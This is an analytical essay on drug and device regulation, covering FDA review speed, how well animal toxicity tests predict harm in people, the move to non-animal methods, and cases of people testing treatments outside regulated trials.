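Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, found that the typical drug approval time fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 by 2002, and attributed about two thirds of the fall to the user fee system. Most of the improvement came in the system's first five years.

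In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) compared the benefits and harms of faster approval. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years had been lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound, and some of the withdrawn drugs would surely have been approved under the old system too.

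On those figures the reform was a clear success, but the first figure depends on how much a year of life is worth. Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of having the drugs sooner and converted it into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, puts that value at $18 billion to $31 billion, which becomes 180,000 to 310,000 years if each is worth $100,000. The article says a year of life might reasonably be worth up to $300,000, which would reduce the gain to between 60,000 and about 103,000 years. The low end of that range is barely above the worst-case loss. The gains probably still outweigh the losses, but by much less than five to one.

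The upper bound on losses also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale and turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter looked for such drugs. He reasoned that if a deadline makes reviewers hurry, the drugs they approve just before it should have more safety problems later.

The first part of this claim is well supported. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline took effect, a high-priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines, approvals didn't bunch in the sixth month.

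Carpenter and colleagues then studied 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The last-minute drugs had about three times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and about seven times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that reviewers short of time skimped on the final discussions about labels and warnings.

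The FDA disputed this finding from the start and found mistakes in an earlier version that Carpenter published in 2008. He admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected result, in which 15% of 88 last-minute drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases can change the result a lot.

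Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*, using what they considered clean data and adding confounding factors the study had omitted. The link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the result, but their objection is reasonable. A drug with puzzling side effects takes longer to discuss, so it tends to end up near the deadline, while reviewers can clear a simple drug early. That alone could produce Carpenter's pattern, even if reviewers didn't rush.

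Deadlines probably shift when drugs are approved. It is unclear whether they make drugs more dangerous, and the number of drugs involved may be too small to tell.

Pearce would replace much of the testing before approval with closer monitoring afterwards, but the record of monitoring is not very encouraging. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to order studies and change labels once a drug was on sale. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, a review of 560 drugs found that the law made no overall difference to how soon the FDA took its first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier.

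All the user-fee studies cover the months after a company has finished its trials. A faster review at that stage exposes paying patients to a drug sooner but doesn't change the risk to trial participants.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

Medical devices allow a better test, because the FDA sometimes relaxes its rules for one type of device but not for similar ones. It sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices are the riskiest and usually need clinical trials before they can be sold. A Class II device usually only has to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most makers of Class I devices just register with the FDA. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, getting a device to market cost an average of $75 million by the Class III route and $24 million by the Class II route.

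Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved down a class with similar types that stayed where they were. The two groups had followed the same trends for years before the moves, and companies found it hard to predict which devices the FDA would move, so the comparison is fairly convincing.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
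| New patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

Moving devices from Class III to Class II had the largest effect on innovation. Patents and new devices at least doubled, and by some comparisons quadrupled. The number of companies entering the field for the first time rose by 600%, but from a low base of one new company every ten years for each type of device. Small companies with little experience of the FDA responded most. This is good evidence that approval costs stop some projects altogether.

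The injury figures for those devices are less reassuring than "no clear change" implies. Rogers had only 12 such device types, so a real increase in injuries could easily go undetected. His preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations that would matter if it were real. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described the results of an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy.

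The fall in injuries from the simpler devices is more surprising. Rogers thinks companies became more careful because they lost the defence against lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them. Injuries fell most for devices made by large companies, which have more to lose in court, and didn't fall after a later round of deregulation, when the companies affected had already lost that defence.

The effect of deregulation also seems to depend on how long a type of device has existed. Rogers found that newer types tended to become more dangerous after deregulation and older ones safer, with the turning point at about 30 years for Class III devices and 63 for Class II. These are rough estimates from a line fitted to scattered data, but the reasoning behind them is sensible, since after 30 years engineers know how a device fails and learn little from another trial.

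Two earlier studies looked at riskier products. Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk heart device waited about a third longer than later applicants, which gives small firms a reason to let others go first. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) studied stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Europe required less testing than the United States before companies could sell them, so European patients got them sooner but their doctors knew less about how well each one worked. Grennan and Town estimated that the American amount of testing was close to the best balance between earlier access and better information.

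The device studies mostly measure what happens once products are on sale, but they come closer to the question of testing than the drug studies do. When a device drops from Class III to Class II, its maker can often skip the clinical trial, so the first large group to use it is ordinary patients, whom nobody monitors as closely as trial participants. Rogers didn't find a large rise in injuries, as he probably would have if cutting trials always caused one. But he studied established devices that the FDA had picked because it thought them fairly safe.

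The implant company's device, by contrast, is new and goes into the brain, and engineers are still finding out how it fails. Rogers himself accepts that strict review makes sense for high-risk, groundbreaking products, and his results give the company no reason to think it could safely skip a trial.

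## Does less animal testing make the first human trials more dangerous?

Animal experiments catch some dangers before a drug or device reaches its first volunteer, but in one large industry comparison they gave no warning of about half the side effects that later appeared in Phase I trials. How much restricting these experiments endangers people therefore depends on which tests companies drop and what they use instead.

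### Scoring a safety test

In a hypothetical example, companies test 100 drugs on animals and then give all of them to people, regardless of the animal results. Twenty of the drugs harm people.

| | Harmed people | Didn't harm people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals fell ill | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Animals stayed well | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The test's sensitivity is the share of harmful drugs it catches, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Its specificity is the share of harmless drugs it clears, 67 of 80, or 84%. The positive predictive value is the chance that a drug harms people if it made animals ill, 10 in 23, or 43%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a drug is harmless to people if it left animals well, 67 in 77, or 87%.

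Of the 100 drugs, 80 were harmless, so someone who skipped the animal tests and called every drug safe would have been right 80% of the time. Among drugs with a clean animal result, 87% were harmless. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 13%, which is useful but far from a guarantee of safety.

Many researchers prefer likelihood ratios to predictive values because likelihood ratios don't change with how common harm is. In the example, harmful drugs made animals ill about three times as often as harmless ones did (50% against 16%), so the positive likelihood ratio is about 3. Harmless drugs left animals well about 1.7 times as often as harmful ones did (84% against 50%), so the inverse negative likelihood ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative, and researchers usually call a ratio above 10 strong.

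### How well animals predict harm in people

The example closely follows real figures. Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, pooled drug companies' data on 182 molecules tested in both animals and Phase I trials. They compared the results organ by organ and found a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 84%, a positive predictive value of 43% and a negative predictive value of 86%. They concluded that a clean animal result "strongly predicts a similar outcome in the clinic".

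That conclusion is too generous to animal tests. Their four figures imply that about 80% of the comparisons involved no human side effect, so a clean animal result was correct only about six percentage points more often than simply assuming safety. Most of the researchers also worked for companies that rely on these tests.

*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026), the largest comparison so far, supports the more cautious reading. It matched findings in mice, rats, rabbits, dogs and monkeys with findings in people for 7,565 drugs. Findings in monkeys best predicted findings in people, with a median positive likelihood ratio of about 4. But the inverse negative likelihood ratio was low for most side effects and usually close to 1 for whole organ systems, so the absence of a problem in animals was weak evidence that people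 would not have it.

Animal findings also predicted some kinds of harm much better than others. Findings on infections were strong predictors, while those on the nervous system and mental health were weak. Precise findings predicted better than vague ones. Liver inflammation caused by the immune system had a ratio of about 322, compared with 2.2 for the catch-all label "hepatotoxicity".

Opponents of animal testing emphasize that a lack of toxicity in animals is weak evidence that a drug will be safe in people. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* (2019) points out that drugs are allowed into human trials on the basis of this evidence, and argues that tests that fail to predict safety in people are unfit for their purpose. This is a serious objection, but companies also use animal results to choose a starting dose and to decide what doctors should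 watch for. If a drug disturbs a dog's heart rhythm at a high dose, the company can start people on a much lower one and monitor their hearts continuously.

This benefit can make animal tests look less accurate, because a researcher will record the dog's result as a false alarm if the careful dose keeps every volunteer well. Liu and Fan tried to correct for this by comparing only animals and people with similar amounts of a drug in their blood. Far fewer drugs had the necessary data, and the number of side effects with a significant match fell from 850 to 94.

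### Which drugs get counted

Supporters of animal testing often cite a study that Harry Olson and colleagues published in 2000. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* reports that twelve companies supplied data on 150 compounds and 221 toxic effects in people. Animals had shown 71% of those effects. Rodents alone had shown 43%, and other species alone 63%.

In the 71% figure, a success means that at least one species reacted. Testing more species catches more harmful drugs but also produces more false alarms, which Olson's team couldn't count because it had selected compounds that were toxic to people. *The Nuremberg Code subverts human health and safety by requiring animal modeling* criticizes pooling species on similar grounds.

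Critics of animal testing cite a finding, included in *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026), that animal studies had identified only 19% of serious side effects discovered after drugs went on sale. But human trials had missed those side effects too, so they were probably among the hardest to find. In *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) reviewed 121 publications, in which reported success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and couldn't identify what made animal results carry over to people.

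All these studies also leave out drugs that never reached people because they made animals ill. If the earlier example included 30 such drugs, and 20 of them would have harmed people, the animal tests would have caught 30 of 40 harmful drugs, a sensitivity of 75%. Anyone studying only the 100 drugs that reached people would still calculate 50%. If none of the 30 would have harmed anyone, the tests would instead have kept 30 safe drugs from patients. Researchers can't find out which case is closer to the truth without giving volunteers drugs that made animals ill.

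### What "90% of drugs fail" measures

A common argument against animal testing is that more than 90% of drugs that pass it later fail. Humane World for Animals uses this figure in *In win for animals, the FDA takes new steps*, and so does the FDA in *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), its report on the first year of a plan to cut animal tests. *The Flaws and Human Harms of Animal Experimentation* traces a version of the figure, 92%, to a 2004 FDA estimate.

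The figure is about right as a measure of how often new drugs fail. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering human trials failed in each period since the 1960s. But a drug can fail without hurting anyone. In an analysis of late-stage failures that Filipova and colleagues cite, 57% of the drugs failed because they didn't work well enough, 22% for commercial reasons and 17% over safety.

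If 100 drugs enter trials, 90 fail, and safety problems cause 17% of the failures, then about 15 drugs fail because of safety. A perfect safety test would stop those 15 beforehand, but 75 of the remaining 85 would still fail, a failure rate of 88%. Safety may cause a larger share of early failures than of late ones, but even if the share were twice as high, the failure rate would fall only to about 86%. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how well animal tests screen out harm.

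The figure also leaves out drugs that companies stopped before human trials. The failure rate among the drugs that reached trials could be 90% whether animal tests had kept 50 dangerous drugs away from volunteers or none. Filipova and colleagues, several of whom work for groups that oppose animal testing, accept that this gap limits what their data can show about the tests. They add, fairly, that nobody knows whether the discarded drugs were dangerous to people.

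Critics can still reasonably fault animal research when drugs fail for lack of effect. *The 5% Problem* argues that when a drug works in animals but not in patients, researchers have learned the wrong thing about the disease from the animals. The participants in the failed trial then took a risk for nothing. But this criticism applies to animals used to model a disease, such as mice engineered to develop something like Alzheimer's. A company could stop using those mice and still need rats or dogs to test whether its drug damages the kidneys.

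### Three trials that went wrong

In 1993 the NIH was testing fialuridine, an antiviral drug, on 15 patients with hepatitis B. Seven developed liver failure; five died and two survived after liver transplants. Tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not revealed this danger. The drug damaged mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and the harm built up over weeks. Scientists later reproduced it in woodchucks treated for longer and in mice with livers grown from human cells, so a better choice of animal might have given a warning. After the deaths, the FDA proposed stricter reporting of deaths and other serious harms during trials, because investigators had attributed some earlier warning signs to other causes.

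TGN1412 was an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the planned human dose, according to the FDA. In 2006 doctors in London gave the antibody to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. All six had a severe immune reaction that caused multiple organ failure, though they survived. The antibody acts on a protein called CD28, which works differently in monkeys' immune cells.

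The European Medicines Agency responded in 2007 with guidance on first human trials. It advised companies to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, as well as the largest dose that animals had tolerated. It also advised them to treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next. With that precaution, the London trial would probably have injured one man instead of six.

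BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug that a Portuguese company, Bial, was developing for pain and other conditions. In a trial in Rennes, France, groups of volunteers took up to 20 mg a day for ten days without serious harm. In January 2016, six more men began taking 50 mg a day. One went to hospital after his fifth dose and later died. The other five received a sixth dose the next morning, and four of them developed neurological symptoms. Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had received far larger doses without a comparable brain injury. Researchers later found that the drug blocked several enzymes besides its intended target. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency extended its guidance to trials with repeated doses, asking for clear stopping rules and a review of the results before each increase.

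These cases show that a drug can look safe in animals and still badly harm people. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember these failures, while a drug that killed dogs and never reached a volunteer doesn't make the news. Regulators responded mainly by making trials more cautious, which protects volunteers whether the earlier tests used animals or human cells.

Serious harm in Phase I is rare. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues analyzed 394 Pfizer trials in which 11,028 healthy volunteers took a study drug. There were 34 serious medical events (0.31%) and no deaths. The researchers linked 11 of the events to the drug (about 1 per 1,000 volunteers) and 7 to trial procedures. Early cancer trials are more dangerous because the patients are already ill and the drugs are often toxic. In a 2005 review of 460 such trials, about 0.5% of the patients died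 from the treatment.

Nearly all of these people took drugs that companies had already tested on animals, so the figures can't show what would happen without those tests. A modest increase in danger would also be hard to notice. Researchers would need about 23,000 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 serious injuries per 1,000.

### What can replace an animal?

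Non-animal methods have made most progress where the danger lies in a single organ or a known reaction.

The best example is the liver, where animal results agree with human ones in only about 50% to 60% of cases of drug-induced injury, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. A liver chip is a small device in which fluid flows past living human liver cells. The chip maker Emulate tested 27 drugs on its version and reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). If the 20 harmful drugs in the earlier example were all toxic to the liver, a chip with that sensitivity would catch about 17 of them, while animal tests caught 10.

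But 27 drugs is a small sample. If ten of them were harmless, a chip that wrongly flagged one harmless drug in five as toxic would still have about a one-in-nine chance of getting all ten right. Emulate also has a financial interest in the results because it sells the chip. In April 2026 the FDA said a liver chip was in the final stages of qualification, the agency's formal acceptance of a method for a stated use. Nexithon Technologies reported in October that qualification was still pending. Even a perfectly accurate liver chip couldn't show whether a drug harms the heart.

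TGN1412 led scientists to develop tests for antibody drugs that expose human immune cells to the drug and measure whether the cells release dangerous amounts of signalling molecules. The FDA presents these tests as proof that human-based methods can outperform animal tests. They are an advance, but the paper the FDA cites in its account of TGN1412 found that a version using whole blood was "poorly predictive" for that antibody.

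Computer models also work well for some narrow questions. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells and correctly classified 89% of them by their risk of causing dangerous heart rhythms. Companies use software to predict whether impurities in a drug could cause mutations. Computer methods made up 49% of the alternatives to animal tests that companies submitted to the FDA's drug centre over 15 years.

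Claims that AI can replace animal tests need more care. The first AI tool the FDA qualified for drug development, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists score liver biopsies from trial patients, so it doesn't replace a toxicity test. Liu and Fan's ToxAgents system answers questions about drug safety, but it draws on their database of past animal findings. They tested whether its answers were consistent, not whether it could predict a new drug's effects. In one of their examples, it gave a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 billion for heart-rhythm problems in dogs. A ratio that large probably reflects a lack of recorded false alarms more than near-certainty, and Liu and Fan warn that extreme ratios can be unstable.

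Alternatives to animal testing are weakest at detecting slow damage and effects that involve several organs. The FDA acknowledges that validated alternatives don't yet exist for chronic toxicity or for harm to a developing fetus. An organ chip may miss a drug that becomes poisonous only after the liver has processed it and the blood has carried it elsewhere. A test lasting a few days could easily have missed the delayed toxicity of fialuridine.

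Side effects on the brain are hard to predict with any method. Psychiatric problems make up 5.4% of the side effects recorded in people for conventional drugs, but less than 1% of those recorded in animals, which can't report hallucinations or despair. Animals can still give indirect warnings. In Liu and Fan's data, movement problems in monkeys were a strong sign that a drug might cause seizures in people, with a ratio of about 20.

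The implant company has even fewer alternatives. Tests on cells in a dish may show that its electrodes are toxic, but not whether a surgeon is likely to tear a blood vessel while inserting them or whether they shift as the brain moves inside the skull. To find that out, the company still needs a living animal or a patient.

### From the 2022 law to the 2026 rule

In December 2022 Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which changed the drug law's wording on tests before human trials from "animal" to "nonclinical tests", a term that covers cells, chips and computer models as well as animals. But the act didn't order the FDA to rewrite its regulations, which still referred to animal studies. Rise for Animals, in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), argues that these references signalled to companies that the agency still expected animal data.

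On 10 April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception, starting with antibodies. In December it issued draft guidance under which companies developing antibodies for diseases other than cancer could replace a six-month toxicity study in primates with a three-month study and a wider assessment of the evidence. In some cases they could use no primates at all. Under further draft guidance from March 2026, companies validating a non-animal method should define the question it is used to answer, explain its relevance to human biology, and show that it works reliably and that the result can support the FDA's decision.

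The FDA announced on 21 September 2026 that it was replacing "animal tests" and similar terms in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The agency says the change doesn't prohibit animal studies or alter the standard of evidence. The public can comment until 7 December, and the rule can't take effect before 4 February 2027. If the FDA receives significant objections, it will withdraw the rule and start a slower procedure.

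Congress may make the change harder to reverse. The Senate passed its version of the FDA Modernization Act 3.0 in December 2025, and the House passed a separate one in July 2026. The House bill would give the government a year to put the new wording into the regulations (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but the two chambers must still agree on a single text.

A drug company must still give the FDA pharmacology and toxicology data before it tests a new drug on people, but it can now argue that some of the data can come from sources other than animals. The law firm Spencer Fane explains in *FDA reports meeting year one goals for reducing animal drug testing* that for antibodies, the agency still wants toxicity studies in a species where the drug has a relevant effect. If the antibody acts in both a rodent and a larger animal much as it does in people, one rodent species may be enough.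 If it has no relevant effect in any animal, the company can rely on an assessment of other evidence, and it loses very little by skipping the animal tests.

The new wording covers drugs and biological products such as antibodies and vaccines. It doesn't change the separate device regulations that apply to the implant company.

Other countries could also slow the change. If another country's regulator still expects an animal study, a company that wants to sell a drug worldwide may run it even though the FDA no longer needs it. Experts cited in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* call international agreement one of the main remaining challenges.

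### Better, or only cheaper?

The FDA argues for fewer animal tests on the grounds that other methods can predict human reactions better and that monkeys cost too much. According to its roadmap, a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates costing up to $50,000 each. The total, up to $7.2 million, is only about 1% of the agency's figure of $650 million to $750 million for developing an antibody, but a small company may still struggle to pay it before it has any human results. The FDA's later report cites Emulate's own cost calculator for the price per monkey.

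Both arguments can justify dropping an animal test, but they have different consequences for volunteers. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would still drop the test if the animals were free. It would if a test on human cells gave a more reliable answer. But if it would run the animal test because it might reveal something new, dropping it to save money gives up a possible warning.

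The Chinese companies that use fewer monkeys by merging two studies into one may lose little information about a drug's dangers. The same could be true of the FDA's shorter antibody studies. Whether shortening them is safe depends on how often the last three months of a six-month study revealed a danger that the first three had missed, and the agency's report doesn't include that figure.

Dropping a useful test without replacing it is more worrying. In the example of 100 drugs, 10 of the 20 harmful drugs reach people if companies give up any drug that makes animals ill, and all 20 do if there are no animal tests. Cautious dosing would prevent many of the extra injuries, but companies would know less about which doses were cautious. On the other hand, patients would gain the 13 harmless drugs that would have made animals ill.

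An animal-welfare law would make first human trials more dangerous only if it made a useful test so expensive that a company dropped it, and the FDA allowed the trial anyway. Because the FDA can refuse, this is less likely in the United States than critics suggest. It is more plausible where a regulator demands less evidence, or where the test was not required but a careful company would have run it.

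The FDA says its progress is "already saving lives", both human and animal. Its report estimates how many animals the changes will spare, but not how many human lives they save. The agency plans to track how many animals companies use, but to find out whether its shorter programmes are safe, it would also have to track injuries in the human trials that follow them.

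## Do people blocked by the rules turn to unregulated testing?

A company that tests its drug in Australia, or skips a monkey study with the FDA's consent, still answers to a regulator or an ethics committee. But some critics fear that strict rules drive people to test new treatments with hardly any oversight. A few people have done this, and some were badly hurt. Their cases are evidence against the rules only if a rule blocked them and they would have followed a less strict one.

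### Phil Kennedy's operation in Belize

Phil Kennedy, a neurologist in the US state of Georgia and a pioneer of brain-computer interfaces, fits the claim better than anyone else. With the FDA's permission, he had implanted electrodes he designed in several paralysed patients. According to the medical magazine Proto (2017), the FDA withdrew that permission after a new rule required him to show that the implants were safe and sterile. He couldn't, because a supplier refused to release the information.

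In June 2014 Kennedy, then 67 and healthy, paid surgeons in Belize $25,000 to implant the electrodes in his own brain. The operation took 12 hours. His blood pressure rose, his brain swelled, and he woke up unable to speak or move. He recovered and went back four months later for a second operation to add the electronics. The wound didn't heal, and according to Business Insider's *This man flew to Belize and paid $94,000*, he had to have the implant removed after a few weeks.

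The FDA's decision was only one of his problems. He had also run out of research subjects and had little money, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Extremes of self experimentation with brain electrodes* (2015). He needed someone who could still speak, to compare the brain signals with words said aloud. Digital Trends reports that he spent a year looking for such a volunteer with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, and found nobody. In Neurotech Reports' *Opening Ourselves Up* (2016), a trade newsletter editor who had known him for years suspected that scientific curiosity and impatience with the barriers had driven him.

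A less strict rule on sterility might have let Kennedy implant more patients who couldn't speak, but he still would have lacked a volunteer who could. For him to do his experiment in the United States, the country would have had to allow medically unnecessary brain surgery on a healthy person, and what happened to him is a good argument against allowing that.

His operation wasn't entirely unregulated either. *Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* (Ganesh, Cervantes and Kennedy, 2022) states that a Belizean committee on human experimentation approved it, as did a committee of Kennedy's own company, which was hardly independent. The case is therefore closer to moving research elsewhere than to escaping oversight completely.

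Using his recordings, a computer could identify the sounds he was silently speaking about 96% of the time. But nobody else was using his electrodes, so other researchers couldn't easily verify the results, a bioethicist told Proto. A regulated trial later achieved much of what he wanted. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with ALS whose implant turned his attempted speech into words with 97.5% accuracy.

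### Self-experiments and home-made gene therapy

Researchers seem to have experimented on themselves less often as research rules multiplied. The cardiologist Allen Weisse reviewed more than 400 self-experiments from several centuries and found far fewer in the second half of the twentieth century, when ethics review spread. Many ethics boards now refuse to let researchers join their own studies, so the rules probably discouraged more self-experiments than they provoked. But Weisse could count only recorded experiments.

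Amateurs can test treatments on themselves without a review board's permission. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, who ran a business selling genetic-engineering kits, injected himself in front of an audience with DNA meant to make his muscles grow, with no obvious effect. A few months later Aaron Traywick, the head of a small biotechnology company, injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment. Home-made gene therapies can cause infections or dangerous immune reactions, and changes to a person's DNA may be irreversible. Zayner later said he regretted his stunt because he thought somebody would eventually get hurt copying such stunts.

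In principle, the rule in their way was the requirement to file an IND and get ethics approval before a trial. But Zayner wanted to show that people could use the technology without asking anyone; he wasn't a drug developer whom the FDA had turned away. A shorter application form wouldn't have changed his mind, because he objected to needing permission at all. In November 2017 the FDA warned that selling gene-therapy kits for people to use on themselves was illegal, and California later required sellers to label gene-editing kits as unsuitable for that purpose. Both measures targeted sellers, since it's very hard to stop someone from injecting themselves at home.

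### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own. Honduras's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional, but businesses kept operating there.

One of them, an American start-up called Minicircle, offers a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Its first trial aimed to enrol 43 people. According to the listing on MedPath, staff would watch participants briefly after the injection and take blood three months later, and participants could report side effects through an online form. With so few people, a side effect that affects one person in 50 has about a 42% chance of not appearing, and if it did appear, someone who had flown home might not fill in the form. A lack of reported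 injuries would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

A newer trial combines follistatin with klotho, a protein linked to ageing. Tundra Space's *Evaluating the Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Combination Klotho and Follistatin* lists a planned enrolment of 30 people aged 50 to 80, including healthy volunteers, with no placebo group. One of the trial's two sites is in Austin, Texas, but CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* says participants only have tests there, such as blood samples and memory exercises, and get the injection at a place "not under FDA jurisdiction".

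This is clear evidence that the company arranged the trial around American law. If it could do everything else in Texas, it had little reason to send people to an island for the injection except that this step was easier to arrange there. Lighter rules might well have kept the trial in the United States.

Faster American trials might not have kept the business in the United States, however. Pharmaceutical Technology reports doubts about whether the FDA would accept data from Próspera, and a suggestion that the zone will mainly serve medical tourists. Unlimited Bio, another company in Próspera, admits that most of its patients come from outside Honduras. A company that profits from selling an unproven treatment gains little from a faster American trial, because it would still have to show that the treatment works before marketing it to Americans.

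### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year.

American rules on edited embryos can't have been He Jiankui's reason for leaving the United States. He returned to China in 2012, before anyone had published a study using CRISPR, the editing tool he relied on, in human cells. His American training and the US ban on such trials suggest displacement, but Congress didn't bar the FDA from considering applications for them until 2015.

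Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade what he did, but they carried no strong penalties, and nobody checked closely enough to stop him. According to Chinese state media, the court that sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. The forgery suggests that they did not expect to get approval. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

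Weak enforcement explains this case much better than strict rules in other countries do, although ambition must have played a part. No reasonable relaxation of the rules would have made the experiment lawful. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from passing it on by washing their sperm, so the embryos faced risks for very little benefit. The changes He made also differed from the natural mutation he was trying to copy, so nobody knows how well they protect the girls or whether they do harm. Unlike Kennedy and Zayner, he put the risk on other people, who couldn't consent.

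### Stem-cell clinics

Far more people have gone to clinics that sell unproven stem-cell treatments. These clinics typically take cells from a patient's fat or bone marrow, or from donated birth tissue, and inject them into a painful joint, the spine or the bloodstream. The FDA exempts some simple uses of a patient's own cells but treats most of these products as drugs or similar medical products that need trials and approval.

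*The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) found 1,480 American businesses advertising such treatments at 2,754 clinics. A similar search in 2016 found 351 businesses and 570 clinics. Turner's improved search methods explain some of the increase, but he also saw many businesses announce that they were opening.

Much of this growth came while the FDA was enforcing its rules less strictly. In November 2017 the agency gave clinics three years, later extended to May 2021, to find out whether their products needed approval and to apply for it. Few did, while many new businesses opened, and most of those Turner found were still selling after the grace period ended. If the sellers had wanted to follow the rules but found them too slow, more of them should have used those years to begin complying. It seems more likely that they wanted to avoid proving that their treatments worked.

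Desperation explains some of the demand. Clinics advertise treatments for Alzheimer's disease, spinal cord injury and autism, often to people with no good alternative. But only 9% of the businesses claimed to treat neurological diseases, while 85% offered pain relief and 47% treated orthopaedic problems. A typical customer may be someone with a bad knee who hopes to avoid surgery. The median price was $4,000 among the few businesses that published prices.

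The best count of injuries, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harms Linked to Unapproved Stem Cell Interventions* (2021), includes reports of 360 people harmed between 2004 and September 2020, and at least 20 deaths. Nine people went partly or completely blind, 16 developed tumours or other growths, and 104 needed hospital treatment. Contaminated products from one Californian company put at least 13 people in hospital with serious infections.

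| Where Pew found the cases | People harmed |
|---|---|
| One study of an insurance company's medical records | 242 |
| Other published reports | 92 |
| Online customer reviews | 21 |
| The FDA's database of side effects | 5 |

Two thirds of the cases come from a single study in which researchers systematically searched medical records. The FDA's database supplied only five, because clinics seldom report injuries and many of the other reports were too vague to use. The true total is surely higher than 360, though some of the patients counted may have fallen ill for other reasons.

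Panama has had strict rules on paper since 2018, when it adopted a decree that treats nearly all stem-cell treatments as experimental and requires trials. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama* (Solis, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has submitted a stem-cell trial to the national ethics committee since then. Meanwhile, the number of known businesses selling such treatments rose from one to six, at prices between $5,000 and $50,000.

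Trials disappeared and unregulated treatment spread, so critics of regulation could reasonably cite this case as an example. But the committee repeatedly complained to the health ministry, which neither warned nor punished the sellers. Most of the researchers belong to that committee, so they have an interest in blaming the ministry. Still, the market shrank noticeably in Australia and Canada after regulators there acted, which gives their account some support. If strict rules were the main cause, enforcing them should have made the problem worse.

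Clinics can also weaken regulated research. Turner (2026) argues in *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims* that clinics have probably drawn away patients who might otherwise have joined proper trials. Recruitment for those trials then takes longer, and patients wait longer for a treatment that works.

### America's right to try

Several governments have created legal ways to get treatments that haven't completed the usual trials. If the rules had been holding back many people, we would expect many of them to have used these options.

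In 2018 the United States passed a federal right-to-try law. It applies to people with a life-threatening condition who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. They can take a drug without asking the FDA if the drug has completed Phase I and its maker agrees to supply it. The law doesn't cover devices, so it wouldn't help someone who wanted the implant company's electrodes.

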